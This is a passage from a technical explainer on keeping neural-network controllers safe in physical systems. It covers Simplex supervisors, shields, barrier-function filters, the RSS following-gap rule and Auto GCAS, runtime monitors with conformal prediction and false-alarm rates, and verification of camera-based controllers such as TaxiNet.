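The supervisor applies the network's command only if the next state would be in S, and otherwise applies the backup, which never leads out of S. A plant that starts in S therefore stays there, whatever the network does. In the example, S contains every x with |x| up to 0.833, so the supervisor replaces the command 1 with −1 and x falls to 0.796.

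For a car closing on another that drives at constant speed, S contains every state in which the car can still brake in time, so the switching condition is the same inequality as in the control envelope for that case. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes ModelPlex, a tool that turns a proved model of this kind into a check fast enough to run at every step. ModelPlex can also check whether the surroundings behave as the proof assumes.

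For many complicated machines, nobody can write down S. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* how a supervisor can work without it. Before passing a command, the supervisor simulates what the backup would do from the state the command would lead to. The command passes if the simulated run stays safe and ends in a state that engineers know to be safe indefinitely, such as a car at rest in a safe place. This requires more computing during operation, and errors in the model matter more as the simulated run gets longer. The simulation checks safety only at separate moments, so engineers need a small margin to cover the time between them.

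### Shields

When a controller chooses from a short list of actions, a supervisor can compute in advance which actions to block in each state. Researchers call such a supervisor a shield, and Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2018.

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor towards a wall. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, hold it or lower it by 1, and then it moves. The designer of the shield lists the hopeless states by working backwards from a collision:

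1. At speed 3 with fewer than two free cells ahead, or at speed 2 with none, the robot hits the wall in this step even if it brakes.
2. At speed 3 with two free cells, braking leads to speed 2 with no free cells. That state is already on the list, so this one joins it.
3. In every other state, at least one action avoids the list, so the list is complete.

Now the robot is moving at speed 2 with four free cells ahead, and the network chooses to speed up. That would take the robot to speed 3 with one free cell left. It wouldn't hit the wall in this step, but the new state is on the list, so the shield blocks the action. The network can still choose between holding its speed and braking.

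If a second robot shares the corridor, the shield can allow an action only if it avoids every state on the list, whatever the second robot does. The list must then cover every combination of both robots' positions and speeds, so it grows very quickly as more robots join.

### Changing the command as little as possible

When commands can take any value, the supervisor can issue one between the network's command and the backup's. In the one-line plant at x = 0.8, every command up to −0.627 keeps the next x within 0.833. Simplex replaces the network's 1 with −1, but −0.627 would be enough.

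For continuous motion, a filter of this kind uses a function h like the one in a barrier certificate. The certificate's condition applied to a finished controller. Here it limits the command instead, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every update:

minimise (u − u_net)²

subject to: rate of change of h(x) under u ≥ −α·h(x), with u within the actuator's limits

Here u_net is the network's command and α is a positive constant. If some permitted u meets the condition in every state of the safe set, h is a control barrier function. For many machines the rate of change depends linearly on u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

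For the car closing on another at constant speed, let p be the gap, w the closing speed and B the strongest braking, and take h = 2B·p − w², which is at least zero exactly when the car can still brake in time. If the command changes the closing speed at rate c, then h changes at the rate −2w·(B + c), and the condition becomes

c ≤ −B + α·(2B·p − w²)/(2w)

Suppose the car closes at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and α is 1 per second. Once the gap shrinks to 45 metres, the filter no longer lets the car accelerate. If the car is still closing at 20 metres per second, it must brake at 2 metres per second squared at 40 metres, 6 at 30 metres, and the full 8 at 25 metres. A Simplex switch would let the car coast to about 27 metres and then brake as hard as it can. Raising α to 4 makes the filter behave more like the switch, because the car may then coast until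 the gap is 30 metres.

The function h has to include the speed as well as the gap. The gap shrinks at the rate w whatever the current command is, so if h were the gap alone, the condition would put no limit on the command.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that uses such filters every day. People anywhere can submit code that drives a group of small robots there. The staff can't verify each program, so a filter changes the programs' commands just enough to prevent collisions.

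### A safe gap when the car ahead brakes

These car-following rules assume that the car ahead holds its speed. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which instead assumes that the car ahead may brake hard without warning.

Suppose both cars travel at speed v. The car ahead brakes at b_lead and stops after v²/(2·b_lead). The car behind reacts after a time ρ, during which it covers v·ρ, and then brakes at b_own and stops after a further v²/(2·b_own). It stops in time if the gap was at least

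v·ρ + v²/(2·b_own) − v²/(2·b_lead)

At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, own braking of 6 metres per second squared and lead braking of 8, this is 15 + 75 − 56.25 = 33.75 metres. (The full rule also allows for the car behind speeding up before it reacts. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that half-second, the safe gap is 39.1 metres.)

On a wet road, the car behind may brake at only 3 metres per second squared. Its braking distance then doubles to 150 metres, and the safe gap rises to 108.75 metres. If the supervisor still uses the dry-road figure and keeps a gap of 33.75 metres, the cars collide 3.4 seconds after the car ahead begins an emergency stop, at a relative speed of about 18 metres per second.

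This calculation doesn't involve the network, so the proof holds even if the network is completely opaque, as long as the supervisor can override it. But the proof requires a true lower limit on the car's own braking, which depends on tyres, load and road surface, and a true upper limit on the braking of the car ahead. An upper limit based only on brakes fails if the car ahead runs into a stationary lorry, because the collision stops it much faster than its brakes could.

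A cautious engineer could assume the wet-road figure all year, but at 30 metres per second, 108.75 metres is a gap of 3.6 seconds, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into it. The car could instead estimate the road's grip as it drives, but then the safety proof depends on that estimate being right.

### Supervisors in use

The strongest evidence from operation comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a Simplex supervisor for fighter jets in which the untrusted controller is the pilot. Pilots can black out in a tight turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. Auto GCAS constantly simulates its backup, a recovery manoeuvre, and compares the predicted path with a digital terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five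 times the force of gravity.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Neither page is dated, so one count may be older. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports a confirmed save of an F-22 in Alaska, which was about 2,600 feet above the ground when the recovery ended.

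Lockheed Martin and the laboratory helped develop the system, so these counts are not independent. Some of the saves are still hard to dispute, because an unconscious pilot can't pull up. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies an intact aircraft into the ground. A count of saves can't confirm this figure, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

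A supervisor can't protect people who switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the designers decided not to count a pull-up as a nuisance if the system starts it less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can also choose smaller safety margins for low flying or turn the system off.

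There is much less evidence for learned controllers. In 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA announced that AI pilots had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board could take over, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. The supervisor with final authority was therefore a person, and a few flights can't establish how often rare failures occur.

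Nvidia describes its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a learned controller with a classical safety system running in parallel. The human driver remains responsible. Outsiders cannot tell how much the safety system contributes without figures for how often it intervenes and what would have happened if it had not.

### When the safety filter is itself a network

Finding a control barrier function by hand is hard for complicated machines, so researchers often train a network to serve as one. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, tested a filter based on such a network in simulation. A wheeled robot had to follow a path from a learned planner, and the filter overrode commands that appeared unsafe. The robot stayed safe in only 46.4% of 1,000 runs.

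Nath and colleagues blame the usual training method for these filters, which enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states. The filter can be wrong anywhere between those states, as in the example of the plant with the hidden cosine. The result comes from one task, and the filter served as a baseline for a competing method, so 46.4% is not a typical success rate. But an unverified barrier function is just another untrusted network, without the proof that was supposed to make the supervisor trustworthy.

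One remedy is to use a verifier such as α,β-CROWN to prove that the condition holds everywhere. Nath and colleagues instead avoid using a barrier function. They collect plans from the large planner in advance and train a small network to follow them. In the main tests, this network has two hidden layers of eight neurons. They then compute a reachable set for each plan, allowing for a range of starting states and disturbances, and store the plans whose sets avoid every obstacle and reach the goal. During operation, the robot follows the stored plan closest to the one the planner just produced.

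Of 126 plans sampled from one planner for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, 78.5% were safe when carried out directly, and 94.4% were safe when the small network corrected deviations. The stored plans also came with a proof for the whole set of starting states. The method gets slower with more state variables. For a full quadrotor, which has twelve, computing the reachable set for one plan took 36 minutes, so the robot can't produce new proofs in flight, but it can reuse old ones. In a test on the simpler quadrotor, checking stored sets against obstacles in new positions took about 0.12 seconds.

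### What the protection costs

Every supervisor gives up some performance, because it must act before a failure is certain. In a traditional Simplex system the loss can be permanent, since the backup stays in control after the first switch. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) propose returning control to the neural network and retraining it while the system runs, so that it stops giving the commands that triggered the switch. Their case studies include a rover in a field of obstacles and an artificial pancreas. The safety proof doesn't depend on the network, so retraining doesn't invalidate it.

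The supervisor also needs a rule for when to hand control back. If it does so as soon as the plant returns to S, a network that repeats its mistake will trigger the switch again, and control may flip back and forth many times a second. This wears out machinery and makes the ride unpleasant. The switch in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) waits until the vehicle is both safe and stable. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

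A well-designed switch doesn't have to act early. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested one on a simulated microgrid, a small electricity grid. The switch took control from the neural network only shortly before a safety violation would have become unavoidable, and it kept the grid safe even when an attacker tampered with the neural network's inputs.

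Mitsch points out that a shield also has a less obvious drawback during training, because the network can only try actions that engineers have already verified and may never discover a better one. He proposes adding the safety margin to the network's reward. The network then learns to stay away from the boundary, and the supervisor rarely has to act.

### When there is no good command left

Simplex requires a backup that can keep the plant safe indefinitely. A car can usually stop. For an aeroplane, which can't, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a holding circle, and for a spacecraft near another, they suggest an orbit that keeps the two apart with its engines off. For some plants, the backup is safe only temporarily. Stopping an insulin pump protects a patient from low blood glucose for a while, but a patient with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long, so somebody has to intervene.

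Even where a refuge exists, engineers may be unable to prove that any backup controller always reaches it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The supervisor keeps one complete, checked plan in storage. It accepts a new command only if the backup can propose a safe plan from the state that would follow. Otherwise, it carries out the stored plan. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, despite sometimes giving unsafe commands. The method still needs a plant model to check the plans, a safe plan to start with, and somewhere safe for each plan to end.

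Two constraints can also conflict. Suppose a car must brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder to avoid the car ahead, but a lorry close behind will hit it if it brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared. A filter that enforces both constraints has no solution. Two separate supervisors would issue contradictory commands, even if each had been proved correct for its own constraint.

One answer is to compute a single safe set for all the constraints, so that the supervisor acts before the car is trapped. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a similar approach in the US Air Force's Auto ICAS, which combines ground and mid-air collision avoidance. It can choose a manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft without hitting the ground. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such integration takes much more time and money than building separate supervisors. A cheaper answer is to rank the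 constraints. An aircraft might put avoiding the ground first, even if that takes it briefly into forbidden airspace.

RSS deals with the lorry by making each driver responsible for keeping a safe gap to the vehicle in front. This determines which constraint the car drops and who is at fault, but the lorry may still hit the car.

### A supervisor with wrong information

The proofs assume that the supervisor has the plant's true state. The car closing at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to avoid a collision. If the true gap is 24 metres and the sensor reports 28, the supervisor does not intervene, even though the car can no longer avoid a collision.

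If engineers can bound the errors, they can add a margin. With an error of up to 2 metres in the gap and 1 metre per second in the closing speed, the supervisor has to act before the measured gap falls below 21²/(2·8) + 2 = 29.6 metres. It should allow for errors in the plant model in the same way. The larger the errors it must tolerate, the more often it steps in unnecessarily.

Errors beyond the margin can make a supervisor dangerous, as false sensor readings did with MCAS. Similarly, if the navigation system wrongly indicated that the aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS's recovery manoeuvre might roll it over and pull it into the ground. The Auto GCAS software therefore monitors the systems it relies on and blocks the manoeuvre if one of them fails, which prevents a false recovery but leaves the pilot without protection against hitting the ground.

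Such extra parts are one reason Hobbs and colleagues advise against a supervisor where a simple controller could do the whole job. The checks also catch only some errors. Software can easily detect a missing signal or a value outside the possible range. But when Waymo's remote assistant wrongly reported that a school bus's signals were off, the answer was neither missing nor out of range. A supervisor that relied on that answer would have let the car drive on, even with the rule "never pass a bus whose signals are active".

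## Can a monitor tell when a controller has left the conditions it was built for?

A monitor can warn a supervisor or a person that a controller has left the conditions it was built for. It can check whether the running system obeys a written rule, whether the controller's inputs still resemble its training data, or whether the system is about to break a rule. These checks need different methods, and a system can pass one while failing another.

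### A rule that produces a running margin

Runtime verification checks a written property on the real system while it operates. It covers only the current run, but it needs no model of the controller or the plant.

Engineers often write such properties in Signal Temporal Logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe how it builds rules from comparisons, such as "the gap is at least 52 metres", and from words such as "and", "always" and "eventually within 3 seconds". Every rule also has a robustness score, the same kind of score that guides falsification. A monitor can calculate it during a run:

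- For a comparison, the score is the measured value minus the threshold.
- For "and" and "always", it is the smallest of the scores involved.
- For "or" and "eventually", it is the largest.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

Suppose a car's gap must always be at least 52 metres, and the monitor measures it once a second:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in metres | 55 | 53 | 50 | 49 | 51 | 54 |
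| Gap minus 52 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Running margin for "always" | 3 | 1 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The car breaks the rule at second 2, and by 3 metres at worst. A more lenient rule might require the gap to always return to 52 metres within 3 seconds. Under that rule, second 2 scores 2, the largest value from second 2 to second 5. Seconds 0 and 1 score 3 and 1, so the car satisfies the rule with a margin of 1 metre. But nobody could have known that at second 4, because the outcome still depended on second 5. For such cases, Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and colleagues developed a monitor in 2017 that gives upper and lower limits for the final score.

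A monitor can check the operating domain in the same way, as long as sensors can measure it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The domain limits the aircraft's position and attitude, which navigation sensors can measure. Roll, for example, must stay within 10 degrees either way. The domain also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor couldn't check this because the data set had no weather information. Only 64% of the training images met the position and attitude limits, and the researchers discarded the rest.

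### Unfamiliar and unsafe

Nobody can write a rule for every condition that might cause a network to make errors, so researchers also build monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data, a method called out-of-distribution detection.

To build a simple monitor, Dario and colleagues measured four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges. They then fitted a curve to the distribution of each property and cut off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects a new image if any of its four properties falls in the extremes.

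A controller can handle an unfamiliar input safely. A camera-based cruise controller that has never seen a bright pink car may still brake for one correctly. But if it learned from drivers who tailgate, an unsafe gap of 20 metres at motorway speed looks just like its training data. Conditions can also be both unfamiliar and dangerous. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives an example in which rain starts to fall, the vision system's estimates immediately get worse, and the vehicle runs off the runway.

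The runway test shows how far apart the two properties can be. On 2,212 ordinary test images, the network failed to locate the runway accurately in 20% of cases. Dario and colleagues report the monitors' results as shares of all images. Converted to shares of the network's errors and of its correct results, they are:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules on position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
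| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% |
| Unusual values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The monitor for unfamiliar images rejected correct and incorrect results at almost the same rate, so its alarms on these images gave hardly any evidence that the network was wrong. With medium artificial fog added, the network was still correct on 74% of the images, but the monitor rejected 79% of those correct results. Dario and colleagues think a high rejection rate is acceptable for rare conditions like this, but they conclude that monitors still reject too many good results on ordinary images to be used in safety-critical systems.

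Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that even very good detection of unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. They argue for judging monitors by how many of the model's wrong predictions they catch. *SAFE* (2025) adds that a general-purpose robot will often meet new tasks, so a monitor shouldn't treat each one as a failure.

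### Forecasting a violation

A predictive monitor tries to raise the alarm before the system breaks a rule. Suppose a program repeatedly forecasts the smallest margin of the gap rule over the next 3 seconds. A forecast of 3 metres is reassuring only if the program rarely overestimates the margin by more than that. Conformal prediction uses past runs to put a limit on the error:

1. Engineers collect 99 calibration runs that they did not use to build the forecaster.
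2. For each run, they record the largest amount by which any forecast was too optimistic. This is the run's score.
3. They sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the limit.

With N runs and an error level α, the limit is the kth smallest score, where

k = (N + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up

For 99 runs and an error level of 5%, the limit is the 95th-lowest score, because 100·0.95 = 95. If a new run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 scores. It exceeds the limit only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

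Suppose the lower limit is 4 metres. The monitor subtracts 4 from every forecast and raises an alarm if the result is negative, as it would be for a forecast of 3 metres. For more complicated rules, *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) calculates the lowest robustness score of any path within the error limit around the forecast, and a negative score triggers the alarm.

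With this monitor, the car breaks the rule without warning in at most 5% of runs. Like the scenario approach, the method needs no model of the plant, but its guarantee is easy to overestimate. The 5% is a share of all runs, so if only 3% of runs break the rule, the monitor could miss all of them and still meet the guarantee. It is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With a set of 99 independent runs, the true error rate has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being above 8%.

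Many robot monitors use conformal prediction to set their alarm threshold. Their designers collect scores from successful runs only, and choose the threshold so that at most 5% of future successful runs trigger an alarm. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any failures, because the calibration data contain none.

### When the calibration runs are no longer typical

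All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent runs under unchanged conditions satisfy this. If engineers calibrate in summer and ice then makes 6-metre errors common, the 4-metre limit is too small. Robot researchers often break the assumption knowingly. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that they usually calibrate on known tasks and test on new ones, because data from the new tasks aren't available in advance.

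Responding to the alarm can also break the assumption. Suppose the car ignored the forecasts during calibration but now brakes at every alarm. Pedestrians who used to wait may step into the road, which changes the forecaster's errors. Recalibrating gives a new limit, which changes how the car behaves and may change how pedestrians respond again.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this loop by adding an allowance for the reaction. The controller keeps clear of everything within a radius r of each forecast position. It starts with a radius large enough to be safe whatever the others do. After a batch of runs, the researchers measure the new error limit q. If q is no larger than r, they set

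new radius = (q + κ·r)/(1 + κ)

where κ combines how strongly the controller reacts to a change in the radius and how strongly the others react to the controller. In a simulation with six quadrotors, κ was 0.6, the first radius was 8 metres and the measured limit was about 1.31. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6·8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, and by the fifth update it had shrunk to about 1.02.

In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the method met its target of keeping at least 90% of the pedestrian's paths within the radius while the radius shrank. When the researchers recalibrated without the allowance, that share fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered later. It also fell sharply when they kept the original error limit throughout. These figures measure how often the forecasts held, so a low share doesn't mean the car hit the pedestrian. None of the methods caused a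 collision in the quadrotor test, so that test doesn't show that the allowance prevents accidents.

The method replaces the assumption of exchangeability between rounds with an assumed upper limit on how strongly a pedestrian can react to a car. That limit is as hard to justify as any other Lipschitz constant. The proof that the radius eventually settles also requires κ to be below one third, so it doesn't cover the quadrotor test, although the radius did settle there.

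Other methods relax the assumption. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to calibration runs that resemble the conditions of use, which requires some data from those conditions. Another method adjusts the limit as errors come in. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that one such method guarantees only a long-run average error rate. An average of 5% could mean 50% in one week out of ten and zero in the others.

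### 360 false alarms an hour

Suppose a monitor checks a controller's decisions ten times a second and wrongly flags 1% of them. It checks 36,000 decisions an hour, so it raises 360 false alarms an hour. If real danger occurs once in 100 hours, there will be 36,000 false alarms for each real danger. To raise only one false alarm per day of continuous operation, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one decision in 860,000.

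Errors tend to cluster. A single odd-looking tunnel might produce 50 flags in a row, which a driver would experience as one alarm. Engineers can require three flags in a row before the alarm sounds. If errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one every 28 hours, but clustered errors would still set it off. The requirement also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of action is uncertain.

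Papers often report false-alarm rates per run, which are hard to compare with rates per decision. If a monitor checks 300 decisions in a 30-second run, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 95% of successful runs.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports rates per run for a surgical robot. The robot performed four tasks, two in simulation and two on real hardware with artificial tissue. The monitor had learned from successful demonstrations how the camera image normally changes after a series of commands, and it scored how unusual each new change was. The researchers recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and ranked these scores from lowest to highest. They set the threshold at the score ranked (19 + 1)·0.95 = 19th,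 which was the largest.

Using a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor detected 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs (2.5%). On average, the alarm came about a second after the failure began. With only 80 successful runs, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.7% to 8.6%. At 2.5%, an operation of 40 such tasks would have one false alarm on average. With a fixed camera, the monitor detected only 46% of failures.

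The researchers caused 230 of the failures, for example by forcing the gripper open or adding drops of blood to the picture. The monitor caught 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 that arose naturally, so the overall detection rate may overstate how well the monitor would do in real use.

Whether such rates are good enough depends on the consequences of a false alarm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms that stop and start again after an alarm. Even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately would lose more time to unnecessary restarts than it saved if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. In 15 comparisons, no real monitor did better than never intervening, although most had looked good by the usual measures of detection and timing. Failures in these tasks only wasted time, however, and many more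 false alarms would be worth accepting if a failure could injure a patient.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor is most useful when the controller is wrong, so it helps less if both tend to be wrong in the same situations. The surgical robot's controller and monitor learned from the same operator's demonstrations, and both process images with the same pretrained network. If the operator always used a grip that would tear real tissue but not artificial tissue, the controller would copy the grip and the monitor would treat it as normal. If the shared network can't distinguish two kinds of tissue, neither the controller nor the monitor can. Huang and colleagues did not test how many of the missed failures had a shared cause like these.

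The runway study includes a clearer case, a monitor that looks for unusual values in the network's last layer. When Dario and colleagues added strong random noise to the images, the network got 82% of them wrong, but this monitor caught only 6% of the errors because the noise had distorted the values it relied on. The monitor for unfamiliar images, which works directly on the images, caught every error, but only by rejecting every image.

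Engineers can reduce shared blind spots by giving the monitor different training data or a different sensor. In the surgical tests, the learned monitor missed one of ten frozen cameras. Huang and colleagues suggest that a dedicated check, without a learned monitor, may be enough for simple sensor faults like this. The check could compare each picture with the one before and raise an alarm if several in a row are identical.

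## What changes when the controller works from camera images or language instructions?

A safety proof needs an exact definition of the set of inputs it covers. For a cruise controller, that set can be defined by ranges of distance and speed, but for a controller that steers by camera, it would have to include every image the camera might take, and nobody knows how to define that set. A monitor doesn't need an exact definition because it can learn from examples what familiar images look like.

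### Every picture of a runway

The usual test case is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for guiding aircraft on the ground. From a camera picture, it estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle. A simple rule then steers. In one much-studied version the rule is

steering angle = −0.74·p − 0.44·θ

where p is the distance to the right of the line in metres and θ is the angle to the right in degrees. An aircraft 2 metres to the right and pointing 5 degrees further right therefore steers 3.7 degrees to the left.

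The aircraft's motion follows two short equations, so this loop would be easy to check if the network always reported the true values. But the picture depends on light, weather and tyre marks as well as on the aircraft's position. The camera and the scene become part of the plant, and no equations predict the pixels. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, observe that a checker would have to define "all images in pixel space that look like a runway". (This is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

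If a tool instead allowed every pixel to take any value, the network might receive a picture from the left edge of the runway while the aircraft is at the right edge, and no controller could be safe under those conditions.

### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a second network that generates runway images. They trained it as a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that another network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator receives the aircraft's position and angle, plus two "latent" numbers that represent everything else that affects the image. The generator and a small network that does TaxiNet's job together form a single network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle.

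The researchers divided the possible positions and angles into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering command in each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever it starts across the runway's width, as long as its initial angle is reasonably small. If that angle is less than 10 degrees, the aircraft settles near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and a generator, unlike an over-approximation, can omit real possibilities. One generator produced only pictures of the gaps between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would not have covered any picture with a dash. The researchers rejected that generator after measuring how far each training picture was from the nearest picture it could produce. They also narrowed the range of the latent numbers in the proof, because values near the limits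 often produced flawed pictures.

Their measurement can't detect anything missing from the training pictures. All 10,000 came from a flight simulator, showed the same 200 metres of one runway, and were shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, tightened the analysis by following two control steps at once. They showed that the aircraft settles into a region of 240 cells, compared with 661 when they reran the original method. They also tried a harder case, a car that must brake for a stationary vehicle, using images with 24 times as many values.

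At first, the tool couldn't prove the car safe from any starting state, even when the car was almost stationary and nearly 60 metres away. Each cell covered 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed, and the controller updated every 0.05 seconds. A car in the slowest cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres per update, but a car at the edge of its cell can still cross into the next one. The tool then treats the car as if it could be anywhere in the new cell. This can happen at every update, so after 100 updates, or 5 seconds, the tool can't rule out a collision, although the real car has moved at most 1.5 metres.

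Analyzing three steps at once proved 27% of the cells safe and left 39% undecided. Simulations showed that the rest were unsafe. When Cai and colleagues reduced the controller's updates from 20 to 5 per second, only 3.5% of cells remained undecided. The slower controller had 4.4% more unsafe cells but was much easier to verify. The researchers stress that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

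In later work, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the generator's latent numbers, so each state produces exactly one picture. This avoids variation that exists only in the generator, but it also excludes real variation, such as a wet road that looks different from a dry one at the same distance. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still describes emergency braking as the benchmark that "remains open".

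### A table of mistakes in place of the camera

Another approach is to leave out the pictures and record how often the network misreads them. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for Boeing's full TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels. They ran it on 11,108 labelled pictures and sorted its estimates into a few categories. These are the results for the aircraft's heading:

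| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A probabilistic model checker can combine such a table with the steering rule and a simple model of the aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The size of the network doesn't affect how long this calculation takes.

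Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the pictures are representative and that conditions don't change. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much this matters. They split the pictures by brightness and found that TaxiNet read the heading correctly in 91% of bright pictures but only 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centre line, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead:

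| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All pictures pooled | All pictures pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the figure for a bright day and just over half the figure for darkness. None of these percentages is a realistic accident rate, because the aircraft model is very coarse. In the version by Păsăreanu and colleagues, which Watson and colleagues adapted, an aircraft that is heading left and turns left again counts as having failed immediately.

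The method also draws a random mistake at every step, independent of earlier ones, but real mistakes tend to cluster. For example, a long shadow could make the network misread several pictures in a row.

The same problem affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested, which rejects suspicious pictures and takes new ones. It rejected 18% of pictures. A dirty lens could cause ten rejections in a row, which would force the aircraft to stop. If rejections were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be only about 3 in 100 million.

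A mistake may still be possible where the table shows zero. None of the 2,101 pictures of an aircraft heading left was read as "right", but by the formula for clean tests, the true error rate could be as high as 0.14%. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) therefore replaces each measured rate with a cautious range.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-part guarantee when taking a model to a new place. For example, there might be 90% confidence that the new place falls within the model's ranges and, if it does, a risk of at most 5% per run. The confidence depends on recordings that someone has to collect in the new place before relying on the guarantee, and it falls if the network makes different mistakes there.

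### How large a mistake can the loop tolerate?

Engineers can also start from the plant and work out how accurate perception needs to be. For example, the one-line plant with a = 1.05 and the controller u = −x stays safe if the command is wrong by up to 0.5. A camera that misreports x by up to 0.5 changes the command by no more than that, so the loop stays safe. This proof doesn't require a description of the images, but showing that the camera's error stays within 0.5 does.

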